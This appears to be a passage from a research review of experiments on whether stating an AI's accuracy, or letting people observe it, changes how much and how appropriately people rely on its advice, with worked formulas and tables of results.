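| Setting | False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | Missed mines (of 50 images with one) |
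|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 (12%) | 11 (22%) |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 (24%) | 5 (10%) |

Only half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block, and nobody got feedback during the blocks. On a questionnaire, the informed group reported more trust in the aid (p = 0.040). Whether the rate they had read was 12% or 24% made no detectable difference.

A worse figure raised trust as much as a better one here, as it did with the hotel reviews, but this result is much weaker evidence that people ignore the size of a number. A false-alarm rate describes only one type of error. The instructions also explained that the setting with more false alarms might find more mines, and the aid's overall accuracy was the same in both settings. A participant who understood all this would have had good reason to trust them equally.

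The result also concerns trust, and participants' behaviour was less simple. Uninformed participants were more inclined to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms. Informed participants hardly changed, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.021). So the informed participants, who reported more trust in the aid, copied its tendencies less. Knocton and colleagues suggest that they may have paid closer attention to the aid's cues and overruled it when they disagreed. However, knowing the rate did not make them significantly better at finding mines.

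### Choosing between algorithms

People also use accuracy figures to decide which system to adopt, or whether to accept one at all, and model cards mainly serve this purpose. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, studied these decisions with a *conjoint experiment*, in which participants choose between made-up options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature sways the choice. The algorithms in their studies forecast political events or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public.

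In their other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice even when they knew almost nothing about the algorithms. They did so even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. If people start out with this much trust, a high accuracy figure can raise it less. The second result also fits poorly with the idea that people adjust their trust to what they learn about performance, because these participants had been told that the algorithm had no advantage.

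In *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) had 661 people choose between algorithms that would help judges decide criminal sentences. The descriptions gave six features, including who had designed the algorithm and how much data it was trained on, but not its accuracy. Participants consistently preferred algorithms trained on more data. When they ranked the features by importance, more of them put the amount of training data first than any other feature. The number of facts the algorithm used about each defendant came second.

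Neither number is a reliable guide to accuracy. Waggoner and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model with only two facts about each defendant predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial product with 137. Participants still treated the size of a number as a sign of quality. It might have influenced them less if the descriptions had also stated the accuracy.

*Algorithms in the public sector why context matters*, a survey experiment by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, did present algorithms' performance but found that it had a limited effect on people's acceptance of public-sector algorithms. Acceptance depended much more on how important people found the problem the algorithm was meant to address and whether they trusted the organisation using it.

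People's preferences in a survey may not predict how much they rely on advice. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, found that participants expressed doubts about algorithms but still used algorithmic advice in specific cases, often at least as much as advice from people. The choice experiments are therefore relevant to the argument that published figures help people select a system, but they provide little evidence about how closely people will follow the system they end up with.

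### The size of the number or its presence

If people treat a stated accuracy as evidence, a high figure should raise their reliance and a very low one should reduce it, but any figure should raise it if they respond simply to seeing a number. The two large sets of results on this point conflict. In the speed-dating experiment, figures of 90% and 95% raised reliance compared with no figure, while 60% and 70% made no detectable difference, but in the hotel study even a figure of 50% raised reliance.

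The speed-dating comparison had about 400 people for each figure, compared with 80 in the hotel study, so its estimates are more precise. But Yin and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and most people have some confidence in their views about dating. Lai and Tan's participants saw the advice straight away, on a task where they could do no better than guess. It seems plausible that almost any sign of competence will sway people who have no opinion of their own, and that people who have already decided need a better reason to switch.

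In the hotel study, Lai and Tan also showed one group the machine's predictions with randomly chosen words highlighted. The highlights contained no information, yet participants followed the machine in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than with the prediction alone. This supports the idea that the mere presence of a figure matters, since a percentage might also make the machine look more sophisticated or draw attention to its answer.

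This can't be the whole explanation, because the "5 out of 10" sentence reduced reliance even though it was longer and more detailed than the plain percentage. Agreement also declined slightly as the claimed accuracy went down. Most likely, people respond to both the presence of a number and its size, and the size has more effect when they can tell whether it is good or bad.

People find a single percentage hard to judge. In school, 50% may be a pass, and someone who reads "an accuracy of approximately 50%" may not realize that a coin toss would do as well. Two figures are much easier to use, since anyone can see that 87% is better than 50%. Model cards would let people make this comparison when choosing a system. People who already have a system need to compare its accuracy with their own accuracy without it. Neither the hotel-review statement nor the speed-dating instructions gave people's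 accuracy without the system. A developer who publishes only the model's accuracy may lead people to rely more on a model that is less accurate than they are.

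## The case that people's own observation takes over

The argument is that a stated accuracy matters only until people have seen enough of the AI to judge it for themselves. The stated figure describes cases that someone else chose, so users who rely on it have to assume that the test was honest and that their own cases resemble the ones in it. A record of how the AI did on their own cases requires neither assumption. If a system was right on 95% of a vendor's test scans but only 70% of the scans at one hospital, the doctors there should go by the 70%, whatever the reason for the gap.

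If people's own observation takes over, observed accuracy should change reliance much more than stated accuracy once people have both. People should also be able to judge an AI reasonably well when nobody has given them an accuracy figure.

### Both figures beside every prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin directly compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy, using the speed-dating task from 2019 and 1,224 workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants again judged 40 cases and saw a summary screen after the first 20. The experiment varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the observed accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%) and the model confidence shown with each prediction (0.5 to 0.8, or 0.8 to 1). This 2×2×2 design produced eight groups of about 150 people.

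As in the third experiment of 2019, all groups saw the same predictions in the last 20 cases, and 80% of them were correct. This time, the stated figure did not have the advantage of being seen more often, because both figures appeared beside every prediction in the second half.

Before the summary screen, the stated accuracy had a modest effect. Among participants whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, those who read "90%" switched to the model's answer about 5.5 percentage points more often than those who read "60%".

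Rechkemmer and Yin report their results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. The table gives the values for the last 20 cases. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each estimate is.

| Measure | Stated accuracy: 90% versus 60% | Observed accuracy: 95% versus 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) |
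| Agreement fraction | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.46) |
| Trust rating | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.90) |
| Belief that the predictions were correct | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57) |

If switching followed a bell curve, the average person who had seen a score of 95% would switch more often than about 77% of those who had seen 55%. The corresponding number for stated accuracy is 58%, where 50% would mean no effect. Before feedback, a difference of 5.5 percentage points in switching corresponded to a *d* of 0.17, so the standard deviation was about 32 points. If the standard deviation stayed the same after feedback, observed accuracy changed switching by about 24 points and stated accuracy by about 6.

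Part of this difference arises because Rechkemmer and Yin set the two observed accuracies 40 points apart and the two stated accuracies only 30. Even after allowing for that, each point of observed accuracy affected switching about three times as much as each point of stated accuracy. Both observed values were also extreme, as the researchers acknowledge. A score of 55% is close to a coin toss, and most people who use a working product will see less extreme accuracy.

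The summary screen had another advantage over the stated accuracy because it showed the model's score next to the participant's own unaided score. Participants averaged 53.6% correct on the first 20 cases. By the formula in the previous section, someone with that accuracy should expect a 95% model to be right in about 94% of their disagreements, and a 55% model in about 51%. Participants could also have compared the stated accuracy with their own score, but they would have had to make that comparison themselves. Some of the observed score's influence may therefore come from the side-by-side comparison rather than from people having worked on the cases it described.

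### A good score makes the claim count

After feedback, the stated accuracy increased switching much more among participants who had seen a score of 95% than among those who had seen 55%. The difference between the two effects was 0.41 standard deviations, and the average effect was 0.19. If the halves of the experiment were equally large and equally variable, the stated accuracy raised switching by roughly 0.4 standard deviations after the good score and had almost no effect after the bad one. The trust ratings showed a similar pattern.

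These results help explain why the stated accuracy seemed to stop mattering after a score of 55% in one 2019 experiment but not in another. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants got better advice after the bad score, and the stated accuracy still had little or no effect. About 300 people saw each stated accuracy together with a score of 55%, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, but probably not one of a quarter. Better advice is therefore unlikely to be the reason the effect persisted in 2019, which supports Yin and colleagues' own explanation, the wider gap between the stated accuracies.

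After people see a model perform poorly, they seem to rely on that experience instead of its stated accuracy, whether that is 60% or 90%. After they see it perform well, the stated accuracy also affects how much they rely on it. People who have seen the model get 95% right still follow it more often if its stated accuracy is 90% than if it is 60%.

### Model confidence changed beliefs more than behaviour

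After each final answer, participants also estimated the chance that the model's prediction was correct. Those who saw high confidence scores gave higher estimates. Before feedback, in the groups with the 55% model, the difference was 7.2 percentage points (*d* = 0.72), but switching rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. After feedback, the scores still affected these estimates (*d* = 0.56) but had no detectable effect on agreement, switching or trust ratings.

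Rechkemmer and Yin suggest several reasons. The confidence score and the participant's estimate were both numbers between 0 and 1, so participants may have anchored on the score when giving their estimate. They may also have treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's self-assessment. Or people may switch only when their belief passes some threshold, which a rise of seven points is seldom enough to reach.

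The result doesn't show that people ignore confidence in general. Each participant saw either only high confidence scores or only low ones, so nobody could compare high-confidence and low-confidence predictions from the same model. Someone who sees "0.9" every time has little reason to treat one prediction differently from another.

### Watching an AI without a stated figure

Participants in the speed-dating experiments never saw whether a particular prediction was right. Yu, Taib and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy*, and Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, gave people no stated accuracy but let them see in each case whether the system was right. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, since they analyse the same number of people and report an identical main statistic.

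The 21 participants checked drinking glasses on a simulated production line. A warning light came on if an automatic monitor classified a glass as faulty. The participant then passed the glass or sent it for examination, saw its true condition, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Everyone checked 30 glasses with each of four monitors. The first monitor was always right. The other three came in random order and were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

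Trust in the three imperfect monitors started at about the same level, then diverged and settled in order of the monitors' accuracy after roughly 20 to 26 glasses. People can evidently learn something about an AI's accuracy from a few dozen cases with feedback, without a developer's help. Their judgments were fairly coarse, though. At the end, trust was significantly higher in the 80% monitor than in the 70% monitor, but it did not differ significantly between neighbouring monitors further up the scale.

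The 2017 paper reports a correlation of 0.9996 between accuracy and final trust, and concludes that people perceived the accuracy correctly. The result is less exact than it looks, because the correlation comes from four group averages and the researchers had rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. On this scale, trust in the 70% monitor fell to 0.33. The ratings can show that people ranked the monitors correctly, but not whether anyone thought the 70% monitor was right 70% of the time.

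The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance. Participants followed all four monitors more than 90% of the time, although by the end they followed the 70% monitor significantly less than the perfect one. They could not see a glass before deciding, so the monitor was their only source of information about it, and following even the worst monitor made sense.

### Failures and successes

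Yu and colleagues found that an error lowered trust much more than a correct answer raised it. On the rescaled ratings, one error lowered trust by 0.17, while four correct answers in a row raised it by 0.20.

A person who just kept count would show much the same pattern, even though it looks like a bias. Suppose a monitor has been right on 16 of 20 glasses, or 80%. Its record falls to 16/21, or 76.2%, if it gets the next one wrong, and rises to 17/21, or 81.0%, if it gets it right. The failure changes the record four times as much as the success because the person already expected a success. Counting also explains why errors reduce trust less late in a block than early on, which Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust.

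Three failures in a row lowered trust by 0.58, more than three times the effect of one. A running average doesn't explain this, because each further failure would lower it by slightly less than the one before. The estimate is less certain than the others because long runs of failures were rare, but it suggests that people may reasonably suspect the system has broken down when they see a cluster of errors.

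### Judging an AI without learning the right answers

In everyday use, people often aren't told whether the advice was correct, so they have to judge it from their own knowledge. This can work when the task is easy. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to mark 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, first alone and then with a system's labels beside them. The system was right on 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, depending on the group. Participants saw no accuracy figure and got no feedback. Some also saw highlighted words that supposedly explained the label.

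Among the 286 people whose answers the researchers kept, the accuracy people saw from the system affected their reported trust more than its explanations did. Average trust scores were between 2.7 and 3.0 for the 97% accurate system, between 2.2 and 2.6 for the 76% system and about 2 for the 3% system. Explanations never raised these scores, and highlighting words at random lowered them for the 76% system.

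The results for behaviour were less clear. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct label for the system's wrong one. When the 97% accurate system highlighted the words that had really driven its decision, people did this in 36% of opportunities. Without highlights, they did it in only 6%, although that group reported the most trust. The system was so accurate that each participant saw only about one wrong label, so these percentages are very imprecise.

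The participants could recognise a bad system because they could judge for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, and the researchers had used only tweets on which all the original annotators agreed. On harder questions, people have to judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this in three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When participants had no information about the model's performance, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. The effect of agreement changed once they learned the model's overall performance.

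How well agreement works as a guide depends on the person's own skill. Take yes-or-no questions again, and suppose the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person's accuracy is *p* and the AI's is *a*, they agree in a share of cases equal to

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*.

An AI that is ten points more accurate than another will agree nine points more often with someone who is right 95% of the time, and that person might well notice the difference. The increase is only two points for someone who is right 60% of the time, and there is none for someone who is guessing. The people who most need advice are therefore the least able to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Looking only at cases where they feel sure is sensible, because they are probably right more often in those cases, but it fails if their confidence is misplaced.

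The formula also helps separate the effect of the score from the effect of agreement, which the 2019 experiments could not do. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on only 53.6% of the first 20 cases. If their errors were independent of the model's, the 95% model would have agreed with them in about 53% of cases and the 55% model in about 50%. A difference this small can hardly explain the large effect on switching, so the score on the screen was probably responsible. For the same reason, participants could not have discovered the model's accuracy by watching it, and instead learned it from a report about their own cases, which they believed.

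### Mistakes that people don't notice

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed more directly how far people's impressions can differ from an AI's real accuracy. Participants read 30 sentences in which shoppers described either a jacket or a laptop. Each sentence came with a label from a fictitious classifier, and participants said whether they agreed with it. They never learned the correct answers. At the end, they estimated how many labels had been right.

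Three of the classifiers made eight mistakes each, making them 73% accurate, and differed only in which sentences they got wrong. One failed on easy sentences, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. Another failed on sentences that about a quarter of people misjudge. The third failed on sentences that fit a jacket and a laptop equally well, such as one from a shopper who planned to buy "a new cheap one". Each classifier had 45 participants.

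| Where the classifier made its mistakes | Labels participants agreed with | Accuracy participants estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

All three estimates differed significantly from one another. The second estimate matches the true accuracy, but this may be a coincidence, because participants in that group also accepted about half of the wrong labels. Estimated accuracy rose with agreement, as one would expect from Lu and Yin's results. Several participants said they had accepted the label when in doubt.

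Without feedback, people see only the mistakes they can catch, not the AI's accuracy, so the case for relying on their own observation is weaker. An AI that fails where its users are also unsure will look better to them than it is. If they want help with exactly those cases, that is the worst place for it to fail. A stated accuracy avoids this problem if the developers tested the model against reliable answers.

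### Aids that get better or worse

People who go by their own observation should also notice when an AI's performance changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, at a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes, but not how many, and got no feedback.

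Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups of 40. As expected, the switch fraction rose with the improving aid, by about two points per block, and fell with the deteriorating one, by about three. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on a system can change without a change in their trust in it.

Participants may not have learned anything about the aid, however. Whenever they disagree with an aid that is always right, their first answer is wrong, whereas with an aid that is right half the time, their first answer is often right. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often with the better aid even if they haven't noticed that it is better. The speed-dating experiments avoided this problem by measuring reliance on the same predictions in every group.

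A lack of feedback could explain the flat trust ratings, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with another 80 people and revealed the correct answer after every image. They expected trust to follow the aid's accuracy. It still did not change significantly across the blocks. Participants who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who had started with the 50% aid, even though the two aids had traded places by the end. (The published test seems to count several blocks from one person as separate observations, so this difference may be less certain than its p-value suggests.)

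Participants' scores rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, but this isn't evidence that they adjusted to it, because someone who always follows an aid scores exactly as well as the aid does. The link between scores and accuracy was stronger in the group whose aid got worse, which fits people who formed a good opinion of the aid early and then stopped checking it. Holland and Neyedli call this complacency.

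This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that trust came to reflect accuracy within 30 cases. The results may differ because the people checking glasses knew that each block had a new monitor, which gave them a reason to start afresh, while the colour aid's accuracy changed by ten points at a time without any announcement. If early experience counts most, as both experiments suggest, people can replace a developer's claim with their own observations, which can then become outdated too.

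People also find it harder to learn how reliable an aid is when they use several at once. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes using aids of different accuracy. When the aids appeared in random order instead of in separate sessions, their reliability affected the students' performance less.

### Claims that survive experience

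Zhang and colleagues also review earlier work in which people often underestimated aids that were good but imperfect. A common explanation is that people expect automation to be flawless, so they notice its errors and give them too much weight. In contrast, participants overlooked many of the mistakes made by the classifier that failed on impossible sentences. Whether people underestimate or overestimate an aid probably depends on how visible its errors are.

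One experiment in their review, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, tested whether a claim affects these impressions. Participants in a simulated warehouse heard that an automated system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was 75% reliable for all of them. Experience with the system did not simply replace the claim, because the groups ended up with different estimates. Those who had heard 60%, or even the correct 75%, underestimated the system's reliability, while those who had heard 90% came closer to the truth.

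## The case that a figure raises reliance without making it more appropriate

A stated accuracy describes all of an AI's answers together. Someone who reads "80%" can expect about one wrong answer in five, but can't tell from the figure which one it will be. According to the third view, a figure can therefore change how often people follow the AI but not how well they choose when to follow it. (The same would be true of a general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes.) The hotel-review study gives some reason to suspect this, since even a false figure of 50% made people follow the AI more.

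If this view is right, a rise in reliance after an AI's accuracy is disclosed doesn't by itself show whether the disclosure helped. That depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the person using it.

### What blind switching does to accuracy

In the 100-case example from the first section, a person who is right on 60 yes-or-no cases gets advice from an AI that is right on 80. They disagree on 44 cases. The AI is right in 32 of these and the person in 12. Suppose the person switches in a share *s* of the disagreements, with no idea which ones to pick. They gain 32*s* correct answers and lose 12*s*, so their final score is

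60 + 32*s* − 12*s* = 60 + 20*s*.

If the AI is right on only 55 cases, it is right in 22 of the disagreements and the person in 27. The score is then

60 + 22*s* − 27*s* = 60 − 5*s*.

| Share of disagreements in which the person switches | Score with the 80% AI | Score with the 55% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 66 | 58.5 |
| 50% | 70 | 57.5 |
| 100% | 80 | 55 |

A person with accuracy *p* who switches blindly, at rate *s*, to the answers of an AI with accuracy *a* ends up with accuracy *p* + *s*(*a* − *p*). This holds even if their errors are not independent, because the share of cases that only the AI gets right minus the share that only the person gets right always equals *a* − *p*. The result is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so blind switching can never beat the better of the two, and the switching rate makes no difference when they are equally accurate.

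Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, derive a similar formula for settings where people see the advice before answering. If people follow a share *A* of the advice, and are no more likely to follow it when it is right, their expected accuracy is *Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*). With a 70% accurate AI (*a* = 0.7), following 50% of the advice gives an accuracy of 50%, and following 90% gives 66%. This improvement requires no ability to tell good advice from bad. For someone who would otherwise guess, the two formulas give the same result.

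People who choose which advice to follow can end up far above or below this line. Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone who follows a 70% accurate AI in 70% of cases could get between 40% and 100% of cases right, while following the same share of advice at random would give 58%. They imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the AI less than before (30% of the time instead of 50%) but choose as well as possible. With the second, they follow it 90% of the time and choose as badly as possible, since the only advice they reject is correct. A researcher who measured only accuracy would think the two explanations equally good.

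In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. More detailed advice and explanations together raised the share of cases in which participants relied on the AI appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told correct advice from wrong. Unlike those additions, an overall accuracy figure does not concern individual answers, so it seems even less likely to help people make that distinction.

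### Separating how much from how well

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to measure how much people rely on AI separately from how appropriate that reliance is. Their *reliance level* is the probability that the switch fraction estimates. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

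The person's shortfall then has two parts. *Reliance loss* is how much worse the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to switch exactly as often as the person did. *Discrimination loss* is the gap between that restricted ideal and the person's actual score, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

Suppose the 44 disagreements in the example fall into two kinds that a careful person could tell apart. The AI is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements of the first kind and in 5 of the 14 of the second. The ideal decision-maker switches to the AI's answer only in the first kind, and scores 84. The table compares this score with the scores of someone who switches at different rates without distinguishing between the two kinds.

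| Switching rate | Blind score | Best possible score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 77.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 68% | 73.6 | 84 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 78 | 81.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |

(Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the better of the person and the AI alone, here 84 − 80 = 4, so that they can compare experiments.)

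The person in the table gets no better at telling good advice from bad, yet their discrimination loss rises and then falls to zero as they switch more often. It reaches zero because someone who always switches doesn't have to decide when to switch. A drop in discrimination loss is therefore evidence of better judgment only if the reliance level stayed about the same.

A reanalysis of the hotel-review data by Guo and colleagues is evidence against this view. Participants who saw the machine's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words instead. Guo and colleagues conclude that the figure helped people tell when the machine was more likely to be right than they were. The two groups followed the machine about equally often, so the difference can't have come from one group switching to the machine's answer nearly every time.

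But the comparison is with highlights rather than with the prediction alone. Highlights may have made wrong predictions look better supported, in which case the figure would look good only by comparison. The machine was also so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from consulting the human answers, so participants could have gained little by judging when to rely on the machine.

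Guo and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants switched more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from switching in the wrong cases. In the blind-switching formula, the switching rate has almost no effect when *a* and *p* are close, so a figure that only changes the rate can't help.

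### A stated accuracy of 75% on loan applications

He and colleagues tested whether stating an AI's accuracy helps people rely on it appropriately, and whether it helps more when an analogy explains the accuracy. They recruited 281 participants online, who decided whether to approve loan applications using twelve facts, such as the applicant's income and credit history. After two practice cases, participants completed ten cases of the three-step advice task and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

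One group of 87 saw only the system's advice. A second group of 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure with one comparison, which said the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid. The system was right on seven of the ten cases, so the stated figure was close to its actual accuracy.

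| What participants saw | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 54% |
| Advice and the 75% figure | 55% |
| Advice, the figure and an analogy | 48% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in agreement, switching, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or reported trust in the system. The one-point gap in accuracy between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.345).

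This supports only half of the third view. The figure did not make reliance more appropriate, but it did not detectably raise reliance either. He and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also point out that only figures of 90% and 95% raised reliance in the speed-dating study, so a null result at 75% is unsurprising.

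In the study's pilot, 20 people working without advice were right only 43% of the time, partly because the researchers had deliberately included hard cases. In the main study, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 42% of disagreements. If they had chosen at random when to switch, they would have scored about 43 + 0.42 × (70 − 43) = 54%. The average across all groups was 52%, so their choices seem to have been no better than random, though the comparison is rough because the pilot was small.

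Just over half of the errors came from following wrong advice, and the rest from rejecting correct advice. Since the system was wrong in only 30% of cases, participants must have followed roughly 80% of its wrong advice but only two thirds of its correct advice. Most of this difference follows from their first answers, which were probably wrong more often than right, as in the pilot.

These results also show why Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Participants scored 52%, but always following the system would have scored 70%, so overall they relied on it too little. Yet when their errors are counted case by case, half were over-reliance.

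One finding from the loan study does fit the third view closely, although it concerns personality rather than the figure. Participants who generally trusted automated systems relied more on the advice whether it was right or wrong. They were more likely to switch to correct advice (a correlation of 0.27) but less likely to keep a correct first answer when the advice was wrong (−0.18). Their final decisions were still more accurate (0.20), as one would expect when the system is more accurate than its users.

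### Why the analogies didn't help

The analogy group made significantly fewer correct decisions than the other two groups. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made people more aware that the system could be wrong, so following it felt riskier than trusting themselves. One participant found the comparison with weather forecasts ironic, writing that forecasts are wrong most of the time.

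The group's 6.5-point loss of accuracy more likely came from choosing worse when to switch, or from happening to start with worse first answers, than from following the system less. Each ten-point drop in blind switching lowers accuracy by only about 2.7 points here, so switching would have had to fall by about 24 points to explain the loss. The tests would very probably have detected a fall that large, but switching did not change significantly.

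Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. Of the 57 who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage had been clear enough without one.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with 248 new participants, who each saw all three analogies, one per block of four cases. The system was right on three cases in each block. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains, but none of the reliance measures differed significantly between analogies. Because everyone saw the 75% figure, the experiment can't isolate the figure's effect, but the results make it unlikely that the first experiment failed because of a badly chosen analogy.

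### Overrating one's own skill

He and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the system too little because they overrated their own ability. On a yes-or-no question, someone who believes a stated accuracy of 75% should switch to the system's answer when they disagree with it, unless they are more than 75% sure of their own. Participants kept their first answer in more than half of the disagreements. If they believed the figure, they must often have felt more than 75% sure, on a task where people without help were right less than half the time.

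The loan study did not measure how well participants thought they had performed, so this explanation was a conjecture. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested it and found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI when they disagreed with it, relied on it less appropriately, and made fewer correct decisions.

The link between overestimation and accuracy is partly a result of how overestimation is measured, because someone who scores badly has more room to overestimate their score. The link between overestimation and reliance is better evidence, and it adds to the case for telling people their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

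### A figure of 76% on visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 master's students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. The screen described the AI as about 76% accurate in the past. Students answered 37.0% correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation of that answer then made them more confident but no more accurate. Because their accuracy stayed well below 76%, the study might seem at first to show people ignoring a good figure.

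The gap between 49.8% and 76% exaggerates how much accuracy the students lost by not always following the AI. The 76% was a rough summary of two different models, one with 87.9% accuracy on its test data and the other with 10 correct answers out of 16. Each half of the session ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, and the detailed analyses cover 206 trials in which student and AI disagreed. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of these trials, or 52%, so always following it in them would have scored only slightly more than the students did.

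In the same trials, the students ended up with the correct answer 65% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. If their unaided score of 37.0% applies to these trials, they gave up about 57% of their correct first answers for wrong advice. The difference between 65% and 57% could be due to chance. As in the loan study, people improved by following a better adviser, with little sign that they could tell when it was wrong.

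Everyone in this experiment saw the 76% figure, so it can't show whether the figure helped, harmed or had no effect. But another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments shows that information about individual answers can help people tell when the AI is right. They gave 80 students ten law school admission questions and an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only its answers accepted 62.5% of the correct ones, and when the AI was wrong they found the right answer 27.5% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, these rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports similar improvements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, for people who could see the AI's confidence in each answer. On the visual puzzles, though, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy.

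### Comparing disclosure with no disclosure

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that tests disclosure more directly. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was genuine in each transcript, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. Random guessing would average 33%. Only some participants were told the AI's accuracy.

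| AI's accuracy | Accuracy undisclosed | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Participants did significantly worse than on their own | Relied on the AI less, and avoided the drop |
| 40% | No significant change from their own score | Relied on the AI less, with no improvement on their own score |
| 60% | Participants did significantly better than on their own | About the same reliance and a similar benefit |

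Disclosing accuracy lowered reliance on the two weaker AIs and left it unchanged for the best one. It never raised reliance, which contradicts the simplest form of the third view. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. They conclude that people relied too much on the weak AIs because they expected them to be better, while the 60% AI met their expectations. If so, a figure changes people's reliance only to the extent that it differs from what they expected. That could also explain the loan study's result, if participants had assumed an accuracy of roughly 75%.

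These results don't show that disclosure improved discernment, though. When an AI is worse than its user, *a* − *p* is negative, so anyone who switches less will score higher, even without telling good advice from bad. This is enough to explain why disclosure protected people from the 20% AI. The trial also couldn't easily detect an effect on discernment, because that AI gave only one correct answer, leaving a single transcript to measure people's willingness to accept its good advice.

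The figure was also unusually helpful because it was exactly true of the five transcripts that participants were judging, whereas a developer's figure comes from other cases. And 20% is so low that people can tell they should ignore the advice without knowing much about their own ability.

### When more reliance is enough

Even if the third view's factual claim is true, it may be a weak objection to disclosure. If the AI is more accurate than its users and they follow it too little, more reliance is itself an improvement. In the 100-case example, raising blind switching from 30% to 50% adds four correct answers. The loan participants could have raised their accuracy from 52% to 70% by always following the AI.

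Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone who follows an AI with accuracy *a* in less than 2*a* − 1 of cases can't match its accuracy, however well they choose which advice to follow. For a 90% accurate AI, the threshold is 80%. A person who accepts only 75% of its advice rejects at least 15 correct answers in every 100 and catches at most 10 wrong ones. Anything that raises this person's reliance above 80% makes it possible for their judgment to improve on the AI's accuracy.

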